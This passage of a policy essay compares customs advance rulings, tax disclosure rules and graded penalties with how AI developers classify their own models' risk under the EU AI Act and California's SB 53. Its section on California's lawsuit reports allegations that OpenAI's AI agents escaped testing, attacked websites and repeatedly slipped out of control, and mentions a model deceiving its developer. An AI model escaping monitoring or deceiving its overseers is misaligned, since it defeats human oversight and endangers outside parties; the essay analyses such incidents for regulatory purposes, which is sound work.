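American regulators proposed a different solution in March 2026. The largest banks, with at least $700 billion in assets, would stop using the current approaches based on internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* adds that the proposal would ban models entirely for credit and operational risk but let banks use some for other risks, and that the regulators rejected the output floor for trading. *One thing missing from US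 Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the proposal set no deadline.

### Which remedies would work for AI?

The shared-loan comparison needs some adjustment. Two banks can assess the same borrower, but each AI developer normally assesses its own model, so different scores may reflect real differences between the models. Developers could instead all test the same open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and report how they would classify it. If five teams got the model to complete about 65% of a set of hacking tasks and the sixth managed only 35%, the sixth team's elicitation is probably weak. An authority would then have reason to look more closely at that developer's ratings of its own models.

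Such an exercise would mostly measure skill. The German banks made reasonable estimates when nothing depended on them, and a developer has little to lose from a high rating on somebody else's model. A developer could pass the shared test and still put less effort into testing its own next release. The answers to a common test set can also end up in a model's training data, a problem that doesn't arise with loans.

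An authority could also set a similar floor for AI by requiring certain basic safeguards for every model above a set amount of training compute, whatever the developer's own tests found. Developers would then gain less from a low score, although compute is a poor measure of danger.

Back-testing is the hardest remedy to transfer to AI. Banks already struggle with it for loans to borrowers that rarely default, and the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers the models for such loans separately. AI catastrophes should be far rarer than those defaults. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 10,000, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 0.99^10, or about 90%, so a safe decade would be very little help in detecting the hundredfold error.

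Developers could instead forecast more frequent events. Before a release, a developer might predict how many of 1,000 attempts by outside testers will get past its safeguards, or which hacking tasks users will get the model to complete within three months. An authority could score those predictions the way supervisors count trading breaches. But a good score would be weaker evidence about extreme events. The banks in Begley and colleagues' study had about as many breaches over the whole period as their models implied, but they had very few in calm years and about two and a half times the expected number in 2007–2009, when accurate estimates mattered most.

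## Can an advance ruling settle the question beforehand?

An importer who isn't sure how to classify a product can ask customs for an advance ruling before shipping it, and the ruling binds customs. This works well for goods that officers can examine. For an AI model that hasn't been trained yet, a ruling could settle how the developer must test the model and what follows from each result, but not what the model will be able to do. AI developers can't get such a ruling anywhere yet, although a few existing procedures resemble one.

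### From request to reliance

Suppose a company plans to import a child's rucksack with a loudspeaker sewn into it, and can't tell whether the tariff treats it as a bag or a loudspeaker. It can write to US Customs and Border Protection for a ruling. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Administrative Rulings* require the letter to give all the relevant facts, such as the product's main use and the weight and value of each material. The company should include pictures and, if possible, a sample. It must also disclose whether, as far as it knows, customs or a trade court has already considered the same case, and it must argue for any particular answer it wants.

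US Customs and Border Protection doesn't answer questions that are hypothetical or already before the trade courts. Its advice over the telephone isn't binding. According to the agency's *Advance rulings* (2020), it tries to reply within 30 days, or 90 if headquarters handles the request, and charges no fee. If officials expect to disagree with the company, they arrange a meeting first.

The ruling binds all customs staff and has no expiry date. It also binds the company, which must use the code it received even while it appeals. But the ruling covers only identical goods, and officers can check whether the company described them accurately. If the company left out something important, or later fits a much bigger loudspeaker, it loses the ruling's protection. Other importers can read the ruling but shouldn't rely on it.

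Customs can also revoke a ruling. If the ruling has been in force for at least 60 days, the agency must first publish its proposal and give the public 30 days to comment. Heartland, the importer of sugar syrup, lost a favourable ruling after American sugar producers objected. A binding ruling therefore commits the authority to treat the goods a certain way only until it gives notice of a change.

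The agency publishes its rulings in a free database called CROSS. By August 2020, the database held over 206,000 decisions made since 1989, including some on pending shipments and appeals. The agency issued more than 3,000 advance rulings in 2019.

Some of these rulings settle only the method for working out a figure. The customs value of identical goods can change from one shipment to the next with the exchange rate or the cost of insurance, so a ruling on a single figure would soon be out of date. Customs instead rules on questions such as whether the importer must add a licence fee to the price. The importer still has to calculate the figure and is responsible for getting it right. The EU will offer binding decisions on customs value from December 2027, according to VATupdate's *Enhancing customs value decisions* (2024).

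Most trading countries now have to offer advance customs rulings. Article 3 of the WTO Agreement on Trade Facilitation requires members to issue them on the classification and origin of goods, and encourages them to issue them on value, according to the World Customs Organization's *Advance Rulings* page.

### Shopping for a better answer

The European version is called Binding Tariff Information (BTI). An importer applies to one country's customs authority, and the decision binds the importer and every customs authority in the EU. Decisions are generally valid for three years, according to the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)* page. The European Commission (2025) reports about 40,000 to 45,000 decisions a year.

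A ruling from one EU country is valid in all of them, so an importer has a reason to ask several countries and use the best reply. The main evidence is old. The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No 2/2008 concerning Binding Tariff Information (BTI)* (2008) examined 340 files in six countries. Officials were supposed to check whether an applicant had also applied elsewhere, but Denmark mostly hadn't checked, and Germany and Greece had no record of checking. Germany issued 19,891 of the EU's 46,066 rulings in 2006. Hungary had refused some applications because it found that the applicants were shopping around for a favorable ruling, but it didn't enter the refusals in the shared database, so other countries weren't warned.

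The auditors showed that shopping for rulings was easy and sometimes happened, but not how common it was, and nobody could say what it cost. Importers didn't have to mention a ruling when they declared their goods, and seldom did, so an importer who received an unfavourable one could leave it out and use another code. The auditors found nobody doing this in 185 import declarations, but they had picked declarations supported by a ruling, which would probably miss importers who were hiding one. At the time, a ruling bound only the authorities. The EU has since made it binding on the holder too.

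Conflicting rulings could last a long time. Between 2004 and 2006, governments brought 156 classification cases to the committee that settles such disagreements, and it often missed its six-month deadline. Four of the six countries also took longer than the recommended three to four weeks to issue rulings.

The rulings seem to have been fairly accurate. National authorities cancelled 1,134 of them in 2006 because the classification was wrong, less than 1% of those in force, according to the Commission. This counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed, but it is well below the 20% of goods that Canada's Auditor General thought had the wrong code.

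It is harder to show that rulings reduce disputes. The International Trade Centre's *Technical note on the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* argues that they make trade more predictable, and the American agency adds that goods with a ruling clear the port faster. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a comparison of disputes before and after a country introduced rulings. Comparing importers with and without rulings wouldn't settle the question, because careful importers are probably more likely to ask for one.

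### Why taxpayers seldom ask

Tax authorities offer rulings too, but taxpayers make little use of them. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) reports that the IRS issued 1,436 advance rulings in 2007, while taxpayers filed 79,479 internal appeals and 30,869 court cases. Many of those disputes probably concerned facts or finished transactions that no ruling could have covered, but the gap is still large.

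The fee and the wait explain only part of why the IRS issues so few advance rulings. In 2007 a ruling cost $10,000 and could take from three months to a year. But before 1987 the IRS charged nothing and still issued only a few thousand a year. Officials also often tell an applicant within 21 days which way they are leaning, well before the final ruling.

Givati's main explanation is that a request attracts the IRS's attention. Suppose a generous reading of an unclear rule would save a company $1 million in tax, and IRS specialists would reject that reading half the time. If the company asks and then goes ahead whatever the answer, it expects to pay $500,000 plus the fee. If it doesn't ask, and the IRS examines one return in 100, it expects to pay at most $5,000. The IRS examines some very large companies every year, but its examiners don't notice every doubtful item. If they have a 30% chance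 of noticing this one, such a company still expects to pay only $150,000.

Ruling requests also go to specialists at the national office, who make fewer mistakes than the local offices that carry out audits. A taxpayer can appeal mistakes that cost it money and keep quiet about those that save it money, so it prefers the less expert examiner. The IRS may also be stricter in a ruling than in an audit, because it publishes the ruling and other taxpayers will cite it.

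Finally, a company that has already completed a transaction is in a stronger position than one still requesting a ruling. It can't back out, so it will fight, and the IRS may concede a sympathetic case to avoid losing in court and setting a precedent. A company that withdraws its request after a discouraging meeting doesn't return to the position it had before asking, because the IRS tells the local office what the ruling would probably have been.

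A ruling does protect a taxpayer against penalties. Givati thinks this protection is worth little when the law is unclear, because a taxpayer with a defensible reading is unlikely to be penalized anyway. On this argument, taxpayers will request rulings mostly when they would be noticed anyway or when they need certainty before a large investment. Importers fit that description better than most taxpayers, since they may ship the same product for years and would repeat a wrong code on every shipment.

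### When rulings become favours

A private ruling can also give a company favourable treatment. In 2014 journalists published hundreds of leaked rulings from Luxembourg that had helped multinational companies cut their tax bills. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that Ireland had given Apple unlawful state aid through two tax rulings, and Apple owed about €13 billion. But the European Commission lost similar cases about Fiat and Starbucks, so a ruling that suits the company isn't necessarily unlawful.

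Publishing advance rulings makes favours harder to give. American tax rulings were secret until the IRS lost two court cases in the 1970s, and since 1977 it has published them with the names removed. The campaign group Tax Justice Network asks whether even mandatory publication would be enough, or whether governments should abolish advance rulings. It sees much less risk in rulings that two or more countries negotiate together.

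But disclosure also deters applicants. International Tax Review's *Authorities and taxpayers say ‘rulings have got a bad rep’* reports that tax directors are turning away from rulings as disclosure rules expand. American customs has a reasonable compromise. It publishes the ruling but leaves out genuine trade secrets, and an applicant who disagrees about what is secret can withdraw the request before the ruling comes out.

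### What a developer can ask for now

Article 52 of the EU AI Act contains the closest thing to a request for an advance ruling. When a developer notifies the European Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, it can argue that the model's characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. Since the duty to notify starts when the developer learns that a model will reach the threshold, this exchange can begin before training ends.

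The Article 52 procedure is still much narrower than a customs ruling. The developer can ask only for an exception to the "systemic risk" label. It can't ask whether a model would be over a cyber threshold, and if the model is below the compute threshold, it can't get a promise that the Commission won't designate the model later. Article 52 also sets no period during which the developer can rely on a favourable answer. Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

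The European Commission also publishes guidelines with legal explanations and examples, and runs a service desk for questions about the Act. These help with unclear wording, but they don't apply the law to one company's facts in a way that binds the authority. US Customs makes the same distinction when it answers a vague request with an "information letter", which only restates the law.

Regulatory sandboxes come closer to giving a developer something it can rely on, but they don't settle the system's risk category. Under Article 57 of the Act, a company can develop and test a system under a plan agreed with a national authority. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority won't fine it for breaking the Act, though the company remains liable for harm to others. At the end, the company gets a report that other authorities should take into account.

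The Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models than it did a year ago. Since 2 August, the AI Office, its enforcement arm for these models, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can evaluate models before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. With these powers, the office could probably support a system of advance rulings, but for now it starts the inquiries and developers answer them. Martino Lena also notes that the office still depends partly on developers' own definitions of safety.

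The US government has begun to categorize some models itself. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury and two security agencies to create classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

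This takes the classification away from the developer, as the European Commission can also do by designating a model itself. But developers take part in the American scheme voluntarily, the model already exists when the NSA decides, and the threshold is secret, so a developer can't plan for it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government still hadn't published the framework it had completed in August. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. American customs similarly both interprets the tariff and applies it, but an importer can read its reasoning and challenge it in court.

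The Commerce Department's testing centre, which examined GPT-5.3-Codex under an earlier name, now has less independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models before release, but it began without statutory powers and has relied on developers' agreement. A developer can learn a lot from either body's tests, but it can't hold a regulator to them.

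### Asking about a model that doesn't exist yet

An advance ruling could have settled several disputes over AI models, because they were about what words meant. Months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could have asked whether a High cyber rating also required protection against the model's own misconduct. Google could have asked whether an update that more than doubled a score was a "material increase in performance". An authority could have answered both questions without testing the models.

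A question about a model's ability is harder to settle in advance. Suppose a developer asks in January whether a model it plans for the summer will be over a cyber threshold. The threshold covers models that can find unknown flaws in "many" well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The developer can't send a sample because the model doesn't exist yet, so the authority has to divide the question into parts.

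| What the developer wants to know | Can the authority answer in January? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Will the training exceed 10^26 operations? | Yes, if the developer keeps to its plan | A ruling conditional on the final total |
| How many systems are "many"? | Yes | A ruling on the wording |
| Which version, tools and number of attempts count? | Mostly | A ruling on method |
| What will the model be able to do? | No | Tests during and after training |
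| What will people get it to do with next year's tools? | No | An expiry date |

A ruling on method would work like a customs ruling on value, which sets how to calculate the figure but not the figure itself. The authority might rule that "many" means at least three out of ten systems, and that it will choose the ten after training so the developer can't prepare for them. The developer would have to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. If the model broke into three or more systems, it would be over the threshold, and if it broke into none, it would be under. If it broke into one or two, the developer would have to treat it as over until an outside team had examined it.

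The ruling could also fix the number of attempts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, it needs 299 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95). With 300 attempts on each of ten systems, at a hypothetical $1,000 per attempt, the test would cost $3 million. The developer would know the cost before it set its budget, and it couldn't stop after 50 failures and declare the model safe.

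A developer could still do only what the ruling required. The authority should therefore borrow the customs rule about incomplete facts. The ruling would be void if the developer failed to disclose that it already knew of a better scaffold or had seen the model do something dangerous outside the agreed test.

A conditional ruling could cover the months of training, when the developer may already be using early versions of the model. The authority could agree that ordinary security is enough as long as the model stays below a set score when training is a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. If the model goes above that score, stricter security begins at once. The developer can then prepare for both outcomes. The ruling should also name the version of the safety framework it applies to. Otherwise the developer could obtain a favourable reading and then change the framework while still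 relying on the ruling.

An advance ruling on an AI model has to expire much sooner than a customs ruling. If the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in the three years that a European customs ruling lasts, and a little under threefold in six months. The model named in the ruling doesn't change, but the tools around it do, and a test that was demanding when the ruling was issued may be too easy a year later.

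A mistaken ruling on an AI model could also endanger people, whereas a customs ruling that wrongly promises a low duty loses the treasury some money. The EU lets some importers keep using a cancelled ruling for up to six months if they had already signed contracts because of it. An authority shouldn't allow the same delay for a model that turns out to be able to attack power stations. It could promise not to punish a developer that relied on the ruling honestly, but keep the right to demand stronger safeguards immediately. Developers would then have less certainty than importers do, which would make the ruling less valuable to them.

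### Would developers use it?

The reasons Givati gives for taxpayers not requesting advance rulings also apply to AI developers. A leading developer is like a large corporation that the IRS examines every year. Regulators know it has powerful models, but they may not notice a doubtful self-assessment of one of them, and requesting a ruling would draw their attention to it. A developer may also prefer to release a model before asking, because regulators will find it harder to restrict a model that thousands of businesses already depend on.

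The wait for a ruling should be less of an obstacle than it is in tax. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so a reply within 30 or 90 days could arrive before training starts. The authority would need enough specialists to reply in that time, and they would have few earlier cases to consult, whereas a customs officer can search CROSS. In 2008 the Commission had the equivalent of one and a half staff managing its database of rulings, and the auditors found that it had missed delays it could have found in the database.

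Developers might also shop around for a favorable ruling. This isn't a problem within the EU for general-purpose models, because a single EU office handles them. But national authorities supervise most companies that claim their systems are exempt from the high-risk rules, and a company could look for the most generous authority. Customs experience suggests recording every request in a shared register, including those the applicant withdrew or the authority refused. As in customs, the authority could publish its reasoning without trade secrets, though here it would also have to omit details that could help an attacker.

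A regulator could require a developer that has already misclassified a model to request an advance ruling on its next one. Ford's 2024 settlement imposes a similar condition, requiring the company to request a ruling before it imports certain new vehicles.

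## What do penalties and credit for confession change?

Without an advance ruling, a developer has to classify its own model and risk an authority later finding the answer wrong. Under customs and tax law, the penalty for a wrong answer is higher the more careless or dishonest it was, and lower if the person admits the error early. The new American AI laws set fines but do little to adjust them in this way, and the fines are tiny compared with what a developer could earn by releasing a model a month sooner.

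### Three grades of fault at the border

US customs law distinguishes between negligence (failing to take reasonable care), gross negligence (disregarding the facts or one's duties) and fraud (knowingly making a false declaration). CustomsMobile reproduces the maximum penalties from section 1592 of title 19 of the US Code.

The importer who paid 2.5% duty instead of 25% on $1 million of goods left $225,000 unpaid. Suppose the goods are worth $1.4 million inside the United States. The table shows what customs could add to the missing duty, which the importer owes in every case. The last column applies to prior disclosure, which means reporting one's own violation before customs finds it. The interest assumes a 7% rate for two years.

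| Fault | Maximum penalty | In this example | After prior disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Twice the unpaid duty | $450,000 | Interest of about $31,500 |
| Gross negligence | Four times the unpaid duty | $900,000 | Interest of about $31,500 |
| Fraud | The goods' domestic value | $1.4 million | $225,000 |

PocketLaw's *Section 1592 penalties for fraud, gross negligence, and negligence* reproduces the statute that sets the reductions. The importer must come forward before customs formally opens an investigation to get them, according to *Customs penalties for fraud, negligence, and gross negligence*, a page from the law firm Great Lakes Customs Law. A false declaration can bring a penalty even when it cost the treasury nothing, up to 40% of the goods' dutiable value for gross negligence.

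The burden of proof also varies. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the rules, the government must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence. For negligence, it only has to prove the false statement or omission, and the importer must then show that it took care. This makes sense when the importer holds the records. An AI developer holds nearly all the records of its own testing, so the argument for making it explain a wrong rating is at least as strong.

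The discount for fraud is large but probably attracts few fraudsters. A fraudster who stays silent and has a 5% chance of being caught expects to lose about $81,000, which is 5% of $1,625,000 (the duty plus the maximum penalty). Confessing costs $450,000, so it is cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught is above about 28%. A careless importer has a better reason to come forward, because once it knows a code is wrong, using that code on the next shipment would be fraud.

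Customs also often settles for less than the maximum penalty. In Ford's settlement, the penalty was slightly smaller than the unpaid duty, although the government had alleged years of misclassification.

### Disclosing a doubtful tax position

The US tax code has a similar scale. The usual penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax for carelessness or a large understatement, and 75% for civil fraud. A taxpayer who files a corrected return before the IRS contacts them about an examination can generally avoid the 20% penalty.

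Taxpayers can also protect themselves by disclosing a position they aren't sure is right. If the position has a reasonable basis, which tax advisers often take to mean about a 20% chance of holding up, the taxpayer can describe it on a special form attached to the return. If the IRS later rejects the position, the taxpayer owes the tax and interest but not the penalty for a large understatement. Without the form, the taxpayer needs stronger legal support, usually put at about a 40% chance of holding up, to avoid that penalty.

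Suppose a business owner claims a deduction that would save $1 million in tax and has a 25% chance of surviving an examination. If she doesn't disclose it and the IRS has a 30% chance of noticing, she expects to pay 0.3 × 0.75 × $1.2 million = $270,000, which includes a 20% penalty. If she discloses it, she avoids the penalty, but if the chance of an examination rises to 90%, she expects to pay 0.9 × 0.75 × $1 million = $675,000. Avoiding the penalty is worth much less to her than the lower chance of an examination, which is also why few taxpayers ask for advance rulings, so disclosure saves money mainly for people the IRS would examine anyway.

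A similar rule for AI might work better, because regulators already watch the leading developers. A developer that rated a model below a threshold could publish how it interpreted the threshold's unclear terms and which results it relied on. If an authority later disagreed, the developer would have to add the safeguards but wouldn't pay a fine. OpenAI did something close to this with GPT-5.3-Codex when it published its view that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Under a disclosure rule, OpenAI would have received credit for publishing that view, even if its interpretation was wrong.

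### Why grade fault at all?

A flat fine for every wrong classification works badly where fair-minded people can disagree about the right answer. It would be simpler, though, because nobody would have to work out what an importer or a developer was thinking. Suppose a careful developer still gets one in ten borderline ratings wrong and is fined $500 million for each error. It then expects to lose $50 million per borderline model, however hard it tries. It might restrict harmless models to be safe, or publish as little as possible about how it decided.

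Graded penalties fall mostly on conduct the developer can change. But like other negligence rules, they can reward a developer for staying ignorant, or for getting a lawyer's letter to support each convenient interpretation of the rules.

California's SB 53 has almost no formal grading of penalties. Under the clause reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), the penalty depends on the "severity of the violation", but the same maximum applies to a late document, a false statement and a breach of the developer's own framework. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that misapplied its own ambiguous framework in good faith would depend on the court treating the breach as minor. By contrast, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

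### Bigger fines or more detection?

In the simple theory, doubling the fine deters about as well as doubling the chance of being caught. The evidence is mixed. The letters to Danish taxpayers raised reported income by changing only the threat of an audit. Criminologists have mostly found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. But in a laboratory experiment by Friesen (2012), raising the fine deterred people more than an equivalent rise in the chance of paying it.

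Evidence from pollution fines suggests that the effects of detection and penalties are hard to separate. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut water-pollution violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came through the regulator's reputation. Mills that hadn't been fined also committed fewer violations, apparently because they had learned that detection could lead to a penalty. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

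This is probably the better guide for AI. A handful of developers follow each other's legal troubles closely, so a first serious penalty could affect them all, though a trivial one would also teach them that they have little to fear.

### Do firms that confess behave better?

The US Environmental Protection Agency waives most or all of the punitive part of a fine for companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that inspectors later shifted their attention away from facilities that used the scheme. The facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been deserved.

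Fewer inspections could make a plant look more compliant than it is, so the improvement in environmental performance matters. But the study can't fully separate the effect of confessing from the kind of firm that confesses. A manager who has already decided to clean up may report old violations as part of the job. Confession is a useful signal either way for a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, but the distinction matters a good deal if the regulator hopes leniency will reform a firm that had no plans to clean up.

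Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to confess violations if they had recently faced enforcement, so leniency seems to work only alongside a threat of enforcement. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that the violations companies reported were typically minor and often involved missing paperwork. An AI developer might likewise confess to filing a report late but not to skipping a test of its model's weapons capabilities. Credit for confession should therefore depend on how complete the confession is.

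### The developer's sum

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act has the same maximum for a first violation and raises it to $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly outside audits from 2028, which should make violations easier to find. In the EU, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan notes that refusing a request for information is itself an offence there.

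Suppose a developer could skip a month of work on safeguards by rating a dangerous model below the threshold. The model would bring in $100 million of extra profit a month until its successor replaces it on a fixed date, so a month's delay would lose the developer $100 million. The developer's yearly turnover is $20 billion. An authority has a 20% chance of discovering the false rating, and if it does, it imposes the maximum fine for one violation.

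| Law | Maximum fine | Average cost at a 20% chance | Chance that would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.2 million | None |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | None |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $120 million | About 17% |

Under the American laws, the developer comes out at least $97 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught, so better detection can't remove the gain. At the same 20% chance of being caught, California would have to prove 500 separate violations to cancel it. The maximum European fine is large enough in principle, but a tenth of it would be $60 million, which the developer could pay every time and still profit.

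These figures are invented, and they would differ for a smaller developer or a less valuable model. But the gap under SB 53 is so wide that the exact numbers hardly matter. If the fine were the only consequence, the developer would still profit from releasing early.

### What the sum leaves out

A developer could lose more than the fine. An injunction that kept the model off the market for three months would cost $300 million in this example. European regulators can restrict or withdraw a model, and people hurt by it could sue for their losses. Employees might leave, and business customers who had relied on the rating might cancel contracts.

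Reputation is the hardest of these to value. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) found that American companies caught misreporting their finances lost several times more through damaged reputation than through legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, with little sign of a separate loss of reputation. The results probably differ because financial misreporting hurts investors, who can withdraw their money, while pollution mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the company. Understating a model's weapons risk also endangers outsiders, although customers might worry about what else the developer had misreported.

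Other lawsuits already go well beyond the AI statutes. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's dangers to the public. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state wants damages, up to $10,000 per violation, and disgorgement, which means giving up the profits. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable, which could change an executive's incentives far more than a fine on the company would.

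Disgorgement alone only takes back the gains of developers who are caught. A developer that gains $100 million and has a 20% chance of being caught still expects to keep $80 million.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the law of public nuisance lets the state act against a danger to the whole community, such as a polluted river.

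The July incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It wanted to limit the definition of those incidents to conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That definition would cover a repeat of the July incident but not a model that only deceived its own developer.

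Much of Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave users and the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards weren't good enough. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of those policies as the monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework.

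The state wants an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, disgorgement, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. This older law could cost a developer far more than SB 53, which was written for AI and has a $1 million penalty, because a misleading statement made to many people can produce a very large number of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 per violation.

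OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other developers had similar incidents, so OpenAI may have a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but its assurances could still have been misleading, as the suit alleges. No court has yet tested either side's account.

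Bonta's suit matters for self-classification because a court could apply the same test to a developer's statements about a risk rating as to its statements about monitoring. Bonta isn't asking the court to decide whether OpenAI put a model in the wrong risk category.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI also shows what happens without clear credit for confession. OpenAI disclosed the July incident publicly and told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Bonta uses that admission against it. Under the customs rule, OpenAI might have argued for a lower penalty, since it went public about two months before Bonta's office said it was investigating. Bonta would presumably have objected that the confession was incomplete. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his allegation that the company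 withheld details about "the full universe of incidents". With a written rule on prior disclosure, the next developer would at least know how much it has to reveal and what it gets in return.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework. If a company promises to monitor every internal run, it violates its framework by missing one. It could defend almost anything if it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring "where practicable". More careful companies therefore take on more legal risk, and their lawyers will tell them to be less specific.

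This objection is serious because OpenAI has already defended itself by calling its framework's wording ambiguous. It is also free to apply risk tiers only where practicable, and could use that to defend the tiers missing from its system cards. The law can't be the only cause of vague wording, however, because Stelling and colleagues found most frameworks vague in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A developer can also weaken a promise before breaking it. The law doesn't prevent this, though PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that a large developer must publish any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days.

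The most direct reply is to require minimum content, since SB 53 only lists the subjects a framework must cover. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat the right level of detail as one of the main choices California still faces. The state could require a framework to name the tests, the score that triggers a closer look, and the person who decides. An official could check those without agreeing on what "severe" means. This would make a broken promise easier to spot, but it wouldn't ensure that the promise was a good one, because developers might choose easy tests.

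Penalties for misleading statements are another way to counter vagueness. A developer can write a weak framework, but it usually also wants to tell customers that its models are safe. SB 53 forbids it from misstating its compliance with that framework, and the case against OpenAI suggests that consumer law can cover broader assurances. Companies may respond by saying less, so rules against false statements work best alongside a duty to say something specific, such as which threshold each new model meets and why.

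### What an employee can report

Employees can often tell when a vague promise is empty because they know what the company did. According to the California Legislature's analysis, SB 53 bans contracts and policies that stop covered employees from taking information to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and bans retaliation against those who do. ZwillGen, a law firm, says the protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities endanger public health or safety. An employee can therefore report a danger even if the framework is too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

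The Act's whistleblower protection is aimed at employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who happens to find a hidden result may have to rely on other laws. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) adds that developers must notify those risk staff of their rights every year. A worker who suffers retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that the Act provides only injunctions and attorneys' fees. Someone who gives up a well-paid job and valuable shares would want more, such as the share of recovered money that American tax and customs whistleblowers can sometimes collect from the government.

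Even a small chance that each person will report could matter a lot in a large team. If 30 people know that a developer hid a bad result, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. Raising each person's chance to 4% raises the overall chance to about 71%. Colleagues influence each other, so the true figures could be much lower. Whistleblowers also can't report results from tests that the developer never ran.

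### When money can't repair the damage

An importer who underpays duty can largely make up the treasury's loss by paying the missing amount with interest, but a developer can't make up for deaths caused by a weapon its model helped to build. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion property loss above which the law treats a risk as catastrophic.

A bigger fine would help only up to the amount the company could pay. An executive who believes the disaster won't happen may ignore even a ruinous penalty.

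Penalties can do more if they apply before anyone is hurt, much as police fine drivers for speeding without waiting for a crash. An authority could penalise a skipped test, a false statement about a rating, or a missing safeguard, and order the developer to withhold the model until it had fixed the problem. But a skipped test is harder to notice than a crash because there is no victim to complain, so someone has to look for it.

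## Which audits correct a self-assessment, and which merely endorse it?

Auditors correct a self-assessment when they find something the company got wrong or left out. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can often buy an endorsement for less than a real check would cost. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on polluting factories in India, where auditors reported far more truthfully once the factories no longer hired them and other engineers checked their readings.

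### Audits that cost less than the measurements

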